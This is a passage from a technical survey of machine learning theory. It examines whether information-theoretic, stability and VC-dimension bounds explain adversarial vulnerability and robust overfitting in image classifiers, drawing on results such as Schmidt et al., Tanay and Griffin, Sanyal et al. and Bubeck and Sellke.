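CMI works much better for classification errors, since every class of finite VC dimension has a learner whose CMI grows only logarithmically with n. CMI is also at most one bit per example, so it cannot reach the most extreme values in the problems of Brown and colleagues.

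Another reply is that the usual bounds scale the information badly. They multiply it by the full range of the loss, which is 2 for the mean, whereas the two losses in a pair typically differ by less than 0.002 when n and d are 1,000. Yueksel showed that the typical difference can replace the range:

|E[gap]| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √( 2 E[Xᵢ²] I(Xᵢ;Uᵢ) )

Here Xᵢ is the loss difference in pair i and Uᵢ is its coin. For the mean of 1,000 points, the rescaled bound gives about 0.0011, close to the true gap of 0.001. But the root-mean-square loss difference also bounds the gap, without an information term, and it gives 0.0017. In Yueksel's measurements for the mean at d = 64n, this simpler bound was only 12–13% above the gap. The rescaled bound is therefore accurate mainly because the loss differences are small, and the information term adds little.

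Uniform stability, an older approach, explains the small gap more directly. Replacing one of the n points moves the mean by at most 2/n, which changes the loss on any point by at most 4/n, so the gap is at most 0.004 for 1,000 points. Stability measures how much an example changes the losses. Mutual information can be high even when that change is tiny, because it measures how reliably an observer can detect the change, and a tiny change can be easy to detect if there is little noise.

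Xu and Raginsky's guarantee for low information still holds. For errors between 0 and 1, their theorem implies that I(W;S) is at least 2n times the square of the expected gap. With 10,000 examples, an expected gap of 10 percentage points therefore means that the model carries at least 200 nats about its training set. However, a model that carries 200 nats or more does not necessarily have a gap.

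## What these bounds say about adversarial error

### The information bound for robust error

Xu and Raginsky's theorem applies to adversarial error without any change. Their proof needs independent training examples and a loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the classifier and one example. The adversarial 0–1 loss, which is 1 if any change within the budget ε fools the classifier and 0 otherwise, meets these conditions. The most harmful change depends on the classifier, but the loss already takes the worst case, so it remains a function of the classifier and the original example. Its average over the population is the robust error, and its average over the training set is the robust training error. It follows that

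|E[robust generalization gap]| ≤ √( I(W;S) / (2n) )

In adversarial training, S is still the set of original examples. Training alters them, but it computes the alterations from S and the current weights, so it is also a randomized algorithm that turns S into W.

The perturbation budget ε does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same number limits both the ordinary gap and the robust gap at every budget. The bound therefore cannot be used to explain why one gap is small and the other large. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports such a difference for a network adversarially trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The network fitted these images even under attack, but it correctly classified only 47% of new images when they were attacked, compared with about 87% when they were unaltered. The robust gap was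 about 50 percentage points and the ordinary gap about 13. If this run was typical, I(W;S) is at least 2 × 50,000 × 0.5², or 25,000 nats. The information bound on the ordinary gap is then at least 50 points, about four times the actual gap.

CMI bounds based on the weights carry over to adversarial error in the same way, but bounds based on predictions for unaltered inputs do not. A classifier could be right on every unaltered input and resist small changes only around its training examples. Its predictions for unaltered inputs would then contain no information about the training set, even though its robust gap would be large. A valid bound has to use the adversarial losses or the predictions for altered inputs.

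### Vulnerable classifiers with no robust gap

Robust error is the sum of two terms, so the theorem gives

E[robust error] ≤ E[robust training error] + √( I(W;S) / (2n) )

Information limits only the second term. A linear classifier chosen before seeing any data shows how large the first can be.

Schmidt and colleagues analyse a population that resembles black-and-white images. Each image has d pixels, each of which is 1 or −1. Each pixel has a typical value for one label and the opposite value for the other, and it takes the typical value for the image's label with probability 1/2 + τ. Suppose that d is 10,000, τ is 0.05, and the typical value for label 1 is 1 at every pixel. A classifier that adds up the pixels and returns the sign of the sum is almost never wrong, because the sum for label 1 averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 100. But an attacker who can change every pixel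 by 0.2 can lower that average by 2,000, to −1,000, so the robust error is practically 100%.

Choosing this classifier in advance makes I(W;S) and both expected gaps zero, as fixing the cut-off at 0.41 did. No other linear classifier would have a small robust error either; Schmidt and colleagues prove that none does once ε exceeds 3τ, which is 0.15 here. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%, which is lower than the sum's.

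The problem disappears if the classifier first rounds each pixel to 1 or −1. This nonlinear step undoes every change smaller than 1, so the robust error is as low as the ordinary error. Someone could also choose this classifier before seeing the training set, so it too has zero mutual information with that set. A classifier with zero mutual information can therefore have a robust error of almost 0% or almost 100%.

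An undefended neural network can also be very vulnerable while having almost no robust gap, even if its mutual information is high. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images, but not on slightly altered versions of them. Suppose an attacker can find a harmful change for 98% of the training images, so that robust error on the training set is 98%. Robust error on new images cannot exceed 100%, so the robust gap is at most 2 points, and closing it would barely reduce the error.

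Adversarial training lowers the robust training error, which leaves room for the robust gap to grow. The CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues has about 25 times the robust gap of this hypothetical network, but only about half its robust error. A small robust gap implies a small robust error only if the robust training error is also small.

### Attempts to use the bounds in adversarial training

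In *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023) add a little normally distributed noise to the weights during adversarial training. In an appendix, they apply Xu and Raginsky's bound to a mixture of the losses on original and adversarial examples. The bound's information term measures how strongly the noisy weights depend on these two losses. They argue that this term is smallest when the losses are completely correlated, so training should bring the network's outputs on an image and its adversarial version closer together.

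They call this argument "un-rigorous", do not claim it as a contribution, and consider the mutual information almost impossible to estimate during training. Their method outperformed the one it was built on. For a large network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 53.0% to 54.2%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.65% to 85.98%. Without a measurement of the mutual information, these gains are not evidence that lower dependence on the training set caused them.

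An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (2022), uses a PAC-Bayesian bound for noisy weights instead. The noise must be small enough that, with probability at least 1/2, it changes every output by less than a quarter of a chosen margin. The paper adds terms that depend on the variances and correlations of the weights. A bound of this type still adds to the robust error on the training set, so it is not useful for a network that is already vulnerable on that set.

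### Stability and the perturbation budget

The perturbation budget does appear in bounds based on stability, which is how much the losses change when one training example is replaced. The argument compares two training runs that start from the same weights, make the same random choices and differ in one example. With a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, an ordinary gradient step on a shared example never moves the two sets of weights further apart. Only a step on the example that differs can do that, and that example is 1/n of the data.

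In adversarial training, steps on shared examples can also separate the runs. Two nearly identical networks may have different worst perturbations for the same image, so their gradients may differ sharply. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, show that this adds at most 2εK to the difference between the gradients, where K limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. Over T steps of size α, the extra separation contributes

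2εK · αLT

to their bound on the expected robust gap for convex losses, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. The number of examples does not appear in this term, so more data does not reduce it.

Suppose 10,000 examples are each used once, the step size is 0.01, ε is 8/255, and K, L and the other constants in the bound are 1. The extra term is then about 6.3, and the other terms total about 0.06. A bound of 6.3 is of little use, but the comparison shows how much the argument depends on the smoothness that adversarial training destroys.

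Wang and colleagues compare their result with a 2021 bound by Xing, Song and Cheng, in which the corresponding term is of order αL²√T and does not depend on the budget. They object that such a bound cannot explain why the robust gap grows with the budget in practice, as it did when they adversarially trained ResNet-18 on four image datasets with budgets from 0 to 8/255. The information bound can reflect this growth only through I(W;S), which may rise if training with a larger budget makes the weights depend more on the sample.

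In *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues compare two bounds for non-convex losses. A known bound for ordinary training is of order T^q/n, while the one for adversarial training is of order T^q ε + T^q/n, where q is between 0 and 1. They propose an algorithm that removes the extra T^q ε term by penalizing the distance between the weights and a slowly moving average of earlier weights. In experiments, it reduced robust overfitting, the late rise in robust test error common in adversarial training. They attribute the remaining robust gap to the limited number of examples.

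Stability bounds, like information bounds, are limited because they concern only the gap. In one of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, an attacker slightly altered the data before training. Stronger alterations shrank the robust gap on the altered data but also lowered robust test accuracy.

### The adversarial VC dimension

An attacker can also change the VC dimension that matters. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define the adversarial VC dimension of a class as the largest number of labelled examples on which its classifiers can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers under attack. If this number is D, then training to minimize robust error comes within a of the best robust error in the class, with probability 1 − β, after at most

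C ( D log(D/a) + log(1/β) ) / a²

examples, where C is a universal constant. Without an attacker, D is the ordinary VC dimension.

For straight lines in the plane, both dimensions are 3 when the attacker can move each point only a limited distance. A line classifies a point robustly if the point is on the correct side and more than ε away. With suitable scaling, the signed distance is a linear function of the line's parameters, so requiring it to exceed ε instead of zero does not increase the number of points on which every pattern is possible. The same argument gives d + 1 for flat boundaries in d dimensions. If the attacker can change one coordinate without limit, a useful boundary must ignore that coordinate, so the dimension falls by 1.

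Cullina and colleagues also give a class with VC dimension 1 whose adversarial dimension is at least d. The inputs are points with d whole-number coordinates. Each classifier labels one special point 1 and every other point −1, and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1. For an example with label −1, the attacker succeeds exactly when they can move the example to the special point.

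In two dimensions, take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label −1. Four special points produce all four patterns under attack:

| Special point | Answer on (−1, 1) | Answer on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Wrong | Wrong |
| (0, 1) | Wrong | Right |
| (1, 0) | Right | Wrong |
| (1, 1) | Right | Right |

For example, the point (0, 1) is one step from (−1, 1), but reaching it from (1, −1) requires changing the second coordinate by 2. In d dimensions, the i-th example has −1 in coordinate i and 1 everywhere else, and the special points have coordinates that are all 0 or 1. The attacker can reach a special point from the i-th example only if the point's i-th coordinate is 0. The 2ᵈ special points therefore produce all 2ᵈ patterns, even though each of these classifiers labels every unaltered example correctly.

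The adversarial dimension can also be much smaller than the ordinary VC dimension. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) consider all possible classifiers on an infinite set, with an attacker who can replace any input with any other. The VC dimension is infinite. But the attacker can make any classifier that uses both labels wrong on every input, so only the two constant classifiers matter, and the adversarial dimension is 1.

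### When the best classifier is outside the class

Finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner can do well on ordinary error by choosing the classifier in the class that makes the fewest training errors. Montasser and colleagues proved that this guarantee does not extend to robust error, even for some classes of VC dimension 1.

Their construction starts with 3m inputs that all have label 1 and are far enough apart that no two share an altered version. Every classifier in the class labels these inputs correctly but has a weak spot, where it outputs −1, near each of exactly m of them. No two classifiers share a weak spot, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The population is uniform over 2m of the inputs, and one classifier has no weak spots near any of them.

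A sample of m training examples contains at most m of these 2m inputs. The learner can choose a classifier with no weak spots near those examples, but the sample does not determine which of the remaining inputs belong to the population. At least half of them do, so on average at least m/2 of the classifier's m weak spots are near inputs in the population. The expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4 for some population, even with zero robust training error. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions for every m to obtain a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it has.

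The ordinary gap in this construction is always zero, but the robust gap is at least 25 percentage points for a learner with no robust training errors. Xu and Raginsky's theorem then implies that I(W;S) is at least m/8 nats, or 125 nats for 1,000 examples. A learner can thus overfit severely in robust error even when its dependence on the training set does not harm its ordinary error.

A majority vote among any three of the classifiers solves the problem. No two share a weak spot, so the vote gives the label 1 everywhere and has no robust error. This majority-vote classifier is outside the class, so the learner is improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, but their guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

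*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removes this exponential dependence. Its algorithm draws many random resamples of the training set, finds a classifier with the lowest robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote. Each classifier may misclassify altered versions of many inputs, but on average only a small fraction of the classifiers are wrong at any one altered input. If some classifier in a class of VC dimension d has zero robust error, the robust error of the vote is of order d/n, whatever changes the attacker can make.

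The number of classifiers in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 for a class of VC dimension d. Montasser proved that this dependence is unavoidable for some classes. For d = 10, even 2,046 robust training runs may not be enough, however many examples are available. For ordinary error, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers achieves the best possible rate.

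VC dimension therefore still limits how many examples robust learning needs, if the learner can combine classifiers. But the guarantee is relative to the best robust error in the class, so it does not help when every classifier in the class is vulnerable, as with linear classifiers in the pixel example. Like the ordinary VC bounds, the theorem also gives no useful guarantee for most large neural networks.

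### Why robustness can require more data

VC bounds are for the worst-case population. On a particular population, ordinary learning can be far easier than robust learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple population in which the labels 1 and −1 are equally common, and an input with label y has the normal distribution with mean yθ and standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates. The vector θ is unknown and has length √d, and σ is a small enough constant times d^(1/4). The attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε.

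A learner with a single example (x, y) can set w = yx and classify new inputs by the sign of their inner product with w. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 6 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. For a new input with label 1, the inner product averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so the error is about 0.3%. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 coordinates.

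An attacker can shift every coordinate in the harmful direction, so the noise in w no longer cancels. This lowers the inner product by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates, which noise raises to about 48,500, compared with 10,000 for θ itself. With ε = 0.25, the inner product can fall by about 12,100, and the robust error is about 72%. Nearly all of this error is a robust generalization gap, because the classifier still labels its own training example correctly under every such attack. Averaging yx over five examples reduces the noise enough to bring the robust error down to about 0.6%.

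*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, explains the difference geometrically. The normal distribution is the same in every direction, so rotating the axes can make the two classes differ in only one coordinate. The attacker's limit applies to each original coordinate, and the rotation does not preserve it.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that order ε²√d examples are enough for a low robust error when ε is at most 1/4 but not too small, and that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than order ε²√d / log d. To prove the lower bound, they draw θ at random from a normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is a vector z whose coordinates are typically of size √( n / (σ² + n) ). As far as the learner can tell, new inputs with label 1 are centred on z and those with label −1 on −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract z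 from inputs with label 1 and add it to those with label −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong at least half the time. The logarithm appears in the bound because the largest of d normal coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical size.

The lower bound matters only in very high dimensions. With ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.6 d^(1/4), as in the example, d must be about a million or more before the bound rules out learning from a single example. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. The theorem shows that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, but it does not establish how much more real images require.

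Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image datasets. The networks always needed more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial training reached about 90% robust accuracy with only a small generalization gap. The digits are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed first layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, as the pixel example would suggest. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where they suspected that the training set was too small for a standard network to become robust.

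## The case that adversarial vulnerability is a form of overfitting

Theorists and experimenters have found several ways that fitting the chance details of a training set can make a classifier vulnerable to small adversarial changes to ordinary inputs. Some of these mechanisms raise the robust error while barely widening either the ordinary or the robust generalization gap.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

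*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose each input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, is 1 for one label and −1 for the other, and the second, x₂, is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. One classifier uses the sign of x₁, and another uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. Both label practically every input correctly, because 100x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But an attacker has to move an input by 1 to fool the first classifier and by only 0.01 to fool the second. A change of 0.01 in x₂ is ten standard deviations, so ordinary testing would never reveal the problem.

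Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They compare each linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. The nearest-centroid boundary bisects the line between the two means at right angles. Tilting it about the midpoint by an angle δ multiplies its distance from each mean by cos δ. In the example, δ is 89.4° and cos δ is 0.01.

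Training can produce such a tilt when the classifier has to fit every example. If x₁ alone puts a few training examples on the wrong side of the boundary, chance differences in x₂ may still separate them. Since x₂ varies so little, this requires a very large weight on x₂. Regularization that penalizes large weights discourages this.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on artificial images whose left half was noise and whose right half was all black or all white. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so the lowest achievable error was 2.5%. A regularized support vector machine misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularization, it fitted every training image and the angle was 87°, which put the boundary about 20 times closer to the class means. The changes needed to fool it were barely visible.

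They then trained support vector machines to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST at seven levels of regularization. The angle rose from 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. At the three weakest levels, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the images vary little.

This is clear evidence that overfitting can make a linear classifier vulnerable, but the same experiments produced vulnerability without overfitting. The angle also rose at the stronger levels of regularization, where the test error was still falling. Rescaling each pixel before training lowered the test error slightly, to 1.2%, but the angle was 86°. Whitening, which equalizes the variance in every direction, gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of almost exactly 90°, and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool the classifier. After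 rescaling, a direction with little variance needs only a small weight, so the penalty no longer discourages tilting.

The perturbations that fool deep networks also look noisy, so Tanay and Griffin suspected that these networks are vulnerable for a similar reason. But they tested only linear classifiers.

### Weight decay and adversarial training

Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, counteracts tilting by changing which examples influence the boundary. For labels y of 1 and −1, logistic regression minimizes the average of

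log( 1 + exp( −y(w·x + b) ) )

When the weights are small, this loss is nearly linear in y(w·x + b). Every example then affects the weights about equally, and the result is close to the nearest-centroid classifier. When the weights are large, examples on the correct side have almost no effect, and the few hardest examples determine the boundary.

Adversarial training requires a larger margin on every example, because the worst change to the input lowers y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

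*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) compared the two methods for logistic regression on the digits 3 and 7. The attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range. The figures for the undefended classifier come from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues.

| Training | Error on unaltered digits (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6 | 99 |
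| Weight decay | 4 | 59 |
| Adversarial training | About 4 | About 29 |

Adversarial training defended better against the attack it used, but it made the classifier vulnerable to a different one. Setting around 20 well-chosen pixels to white made the adversarially trained classifier no better than chance. The undefended classifier withstood this attack, and the one with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks.

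Galloway and colleagues conclude that most adversarial examples in practice are due to overfitting. Their result supports the tilting mechanism more strongly than it supports this conclusion. Weight decay more than doubled the error on unaltered digits, so the classifier without weight decay was more vulnerable even though it did better on new data. The benefit was also much smaller in a small neural network for CIFAR-10, where weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points under attacks of less than 16/255 per pixel.

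### Memorized wrong labels

A more direct way to overfit is to memorize wrong labels. Neural networks can often do this with little loss of accuracy on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, argue that it is not benign when there is an attacker. A classifier that fits a mislabelled training example gives the wrong answer there. Even if it is right everywhere else, an attacker can fool it on any input close enough to be changed into that example.

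They prove that a few wrong labels can expose an entire population. In the simplest case, the population consists of k equally likely clusters, each with a single correct label and small enough that the attacker can turn any input into any other in the same cluster. Random errors affect a share η of the training labels. If the training set has at least

(k/η) log(k/β)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − β, every classifier that fits them all has a robust error of 100%. The proof is short. With n examples, the chance that a given cluster contains no mislabelled example is (1 − η/k)ⁿ, which is at most β/k. The chance that any of the k clusters lacks one is therefore at most β.

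With 100 clusters, 1% of labels wrong and β = 5%, about 76,000 examples are enough. Around 760 of them are mislabelled, and a classifier that is wrong only at those points has almost no ordinary error.

Neither generalization gap would reveal the problem in this example. The ordinary gap is 1 percentage point if new labels contain the same share of errors. The robust gap is zero, because an attacker can move training examples to a wrong answer as easily as new ones. Only the mutual information I(W;S) is high. It is at least about 4,300 nats, because a classifier that fits every label reveals which labels were wrong.

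Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a problem made from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They produced 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not separate the mislabelled examples from the others and did not fit them, and both the ordinary and the robust error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network fitted every label, and over a range of flip rates the robust error jumped while the ordinary error stayed near zero. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's last hidden layer. On the full MNIST dataset, the robust error also rose much faster with label noise than the ordinary error did.

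Wrong labels also matter for regression, where the output is a number. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that fitting noise can make the adversarial error explode even when the true model is robust. In a linear example of how this can happen, the correct output is the first coordinate of the input, which has variance 1, and the training outputs include noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A million other coordinates are irrelevant and have a total variance of 1.

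If a model fits 10,000 training examples exactly with the smallest possible weights, its weights on the irrelevant coordinates have a combined length of about 10. On a new input, their effects largely cancel and add an error of only about 0.01. But an attacker who can move the input by 0.1 can line the change up with these weights and shift the output by about 1, compared with only 0.1 for the true model.

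### How much wrong labels matter in practice

The clusters in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem are a strong assumption about the data. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version without it. If N small balls, each with half the attacker's radius, are enough to cover all possible inputs, then

(8N/η) log(2N/β)

examples guarantee a robust error of at least 25% for every classifier that fits them.

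But N grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, whereas the experiments found a strong effect with tens of thousands. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the theorem cannot be much improved without further assumptions. For some high-dimensional populations, a classifier can fit exponentially many mislabeled examples and still have almost no robust error, because it gives the wrong label only in a tiny region around each one.

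Neural networks presumably do not make such tiny exceptions. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate the difference with inputs that all lie on a line in a plane. A T-shaped exception can be very narrow where it meets the line and wide just above it. It then affects almost no ordinary inputs, but an attacker can push many nearby inputs off the line and into the wide part. The example does not establish what networks do, and Paleka and Sanyal conjecture a theorem for simple networks but do not prove it.

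Two networks can memorize about the same number of wrong labels and differ greatly in robustness, because it also matters which labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks until they fitted a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness considerably more. Images that people mislabel tend to be unusual, like the rare examples in Feldman's account of memorization, so few other images lie close enough to be affected.

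Adversarial training only partly discourages memorization. Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST, or 9,000 images. Ordinary training fitted all of them. Adversarial training left 997 examples unfitted, of which 994 had random labels. It must therefore still have fitted about 8,000 of the random labels.

Adversarial training also tends to fail to fit rare but correctly labelled examples, which lowers accuracy on similar new images. Using a stronger attack during training reduced one ResNet-50's accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% on unaltered training images and from 95.25% to 81.62% on test images. The gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed, going from 4.7 to 4.4 percentage points.

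Sanyal and colleagues state that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and that networks are much more vulnerable than memorized errors alone would make them. They also blame the features that networks learn. When they trained a network on the 100 detailed categories of CIFAR-100 and then merged its answers into broader ones, it was more robust than a network trained on the broad categories directly.

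### Fitting noise with too few parameters

If memorized noise makes a network vulnerable, a smaller network might be safer because it can memorize less, as Galloway and colleagues argued. Madry and colleagues, who developed the standard form of adversarial training, had recommended large networks. Galloway and colleagues strongly advised against this, arguing that the extra capacity fits noise and helps only against the kind of attack used in training.

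Their own CIFAR-10 network had about 185,000 parameters, 0.4% as many as the large network they compared it with. The large network was more accurate when an attacker could change each pixel by up to about 40/255. The small one was more accurate against larger changes and when they swapped pixels at random. With 26% of the pixels swapped, the small network was right 63% of the time and the large one 32%.

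The law of robustness suggests the opposite. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio of the change in its output to the length of the change in its input. If a classifier's score has Lipschitz constant L and equals 1 for some input, an attacker has to move that input by at least 1/L to bring the score down to 0.

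Their law concerns n training examples with d coordinates each and a function with p adjustable parameters. The labels contain noise with variance σ², so no function can predict new labels with a mean squared error below σ². If the training error is nevertheless only σ² − a, the function has fitted some of the noise, and with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(a/σ) √( nd / p )

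up to logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function have nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Suppose each label is randomly 1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L cannot often be near both values, so there is one label that it gives to a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n examples is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). With p parameters of limited size, there are roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

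For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a network with 1.5 million parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of about 10 to fit noisy labels, while one with 154 million parameters could do so with a constant of about 1. The law supports the view that fitting noise causes vulnerability, but it is evidence against blaming excess capacity, because a network has to be steep if it has too few parameters to fit the noise smoothly.

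*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) proves that a function fitting n randomly labelled examples has a Lipschitz constant at least inversely proportional to the Rademacher complexity of its class. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. For networks with one hidden layer of k units and bounded weights, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(n/k). A class that is better at fitting noise therefore allows a smoother fit. This conflicts with ordinary learning theory, in which higher Rademacher complexity weakens the usual guarantees on the generalization gap.

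More parameters make a smooth fit possible, but a large network may still end up steep, so the law does not refute the measurements of Galloway and colleagues. A smooth fit may also be useless on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with n(d + 1) parameters that stores every training example and places a smooth bump of the right height around each one. Its Lipschitz constant is small, but its output is zero for any input far from the training examples.

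### How far the law applies to real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with adversarial training experiments on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. Because images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. The law then predicts that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning gave 10 to 100 billion, compared with at most about a billion in the robust networks of the time.

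These estimates ignore the constants, which are unfavourable in the proved versions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives the lower bound as

(a/512) √( nd / (cQ) )

where c describes the distribution of inputs and Q takes the place of the number of parameters. With labels between −1 and 1, a cannot exceed 1. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 with c = 1, the bound is therefore above 1 only if Q is less than about 590. The law may be a good guide to how robustness scales with size, but it guarantees almost nothing about a particular image classifier.

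The argument also depends on noise in the labels. Without noise, a smooth function could fit the data perfectly with few parameters. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the difficult part of the task as noise instead. Finally, a large Lipschitz constant does not by itself imply a large robust error, because it describes the function at its steepest point, which may be far from most inputs.

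Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between their law and the robust generalization gap as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, offer a partial answer. An attacker who can move an input by ε can change the output of a function by at most Lε. If R is the mean squared training error, the error on the training set under attack is then at most (√R + Lε)². The error on new examples is at least σ², with or without an attacker, so

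robust gap ≥ σ² − (√R + Lε)²

Suppose labels are 1 or −1 and 5% of them are flipped, so σ² is 0.19. If a function fits the training set exactly, with L = 2 and ε = 0.1, its robust gap is at least 0.15.

This proves that fitting noise creates a robust gap, but the attacker doesn't cause it. With no attack (ε = 0), the same formula still gives an ordinary gap of at least 0.19. The guaranteed robust gap is also larger for smoother functions, because an attacker can't raise their training error as much. The result therefore doesn't show that fitting noise makes inputs easier to attack.

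More and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that does not depend on the number of parameters. Its simplest form is of order n^(1/d), the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) established for inputs without the isoperimetry condition. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this version is of no practical use for images.

### Robust overfitting

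In adversarial training, overfitting appears directly in the robust gap. Ordinary networks can usually keep training after they have fitted their data without doing worse on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this was not true of adversarial training. Robust loss fell at first on both training and test images, but after a certain point the robust training loss continued to fall substantially while the robust test loss rose. The timing of the rise seemed closely tied to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes.

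A simple remedy is to stop training early or go back to an earlier saved version of the network. For a CIFAR-10 network tested against changes of total length up to 128/255, early stopping lowered the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues report that with early stopping, the original form of adversarial training performed as well as the best later methods. Much of the apparent progress since then therefore came only from preventing overfitting.

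This is the most direct evidence that overfitting raises robust error, because the network, data and attack stay the same and only the length of training changes. But in the CIFAR-10 example, stopping early removed only 2.7 points, less than a tenth of the robust error.

The results on label noise suggest why stopping early helps. In the two-image experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, the network learned the correctly labelled examples within 20 steps. By 160 steps it had also fitted the wrong labels, and it had far more adversarial examples than at 20 steps. Bubeck and Sellke note that a network can avoid the consequences of their law if training stops before the network fits the noise.

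However, wrong labels are probably not the main cause of robust overfitting on standard datasets. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, attribute it to correctly labelled examples that are too hard for the network. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks, with six training methods and ten random seeds per method. They took each network at the point in training where its robust accuracy was highest, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong or all 60 got right.

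| Architecture | Wrong in all 60 networks | Right in all 60 networks |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The last two are wide networks with far more parameters than the others. Lee and Chung call the images in the first column robustly unlearnable for that architecture. MobileNet-V2 has nearly six times as many of these images as the largest network, so they conclude that limited capacity is the cause, not corrupted data. This agrees with the law of robustness that larger networks can fit more without becoming vulnerable. But the count alone does not show what the larger networks learned, since they may only have memorized more of the difficult images by that point.

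They attribute the decline to training that continues to minimize the loss on these images after the network has learned everything useful. The network cannot represent the features that would identify the images robustly, so it can only fit accidental details, which an attacker can exploit. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer that cannot use one of two robust features. The proof also assumes that attacks during training never alter the accidental details, so the network has no protection against later attacks on them.

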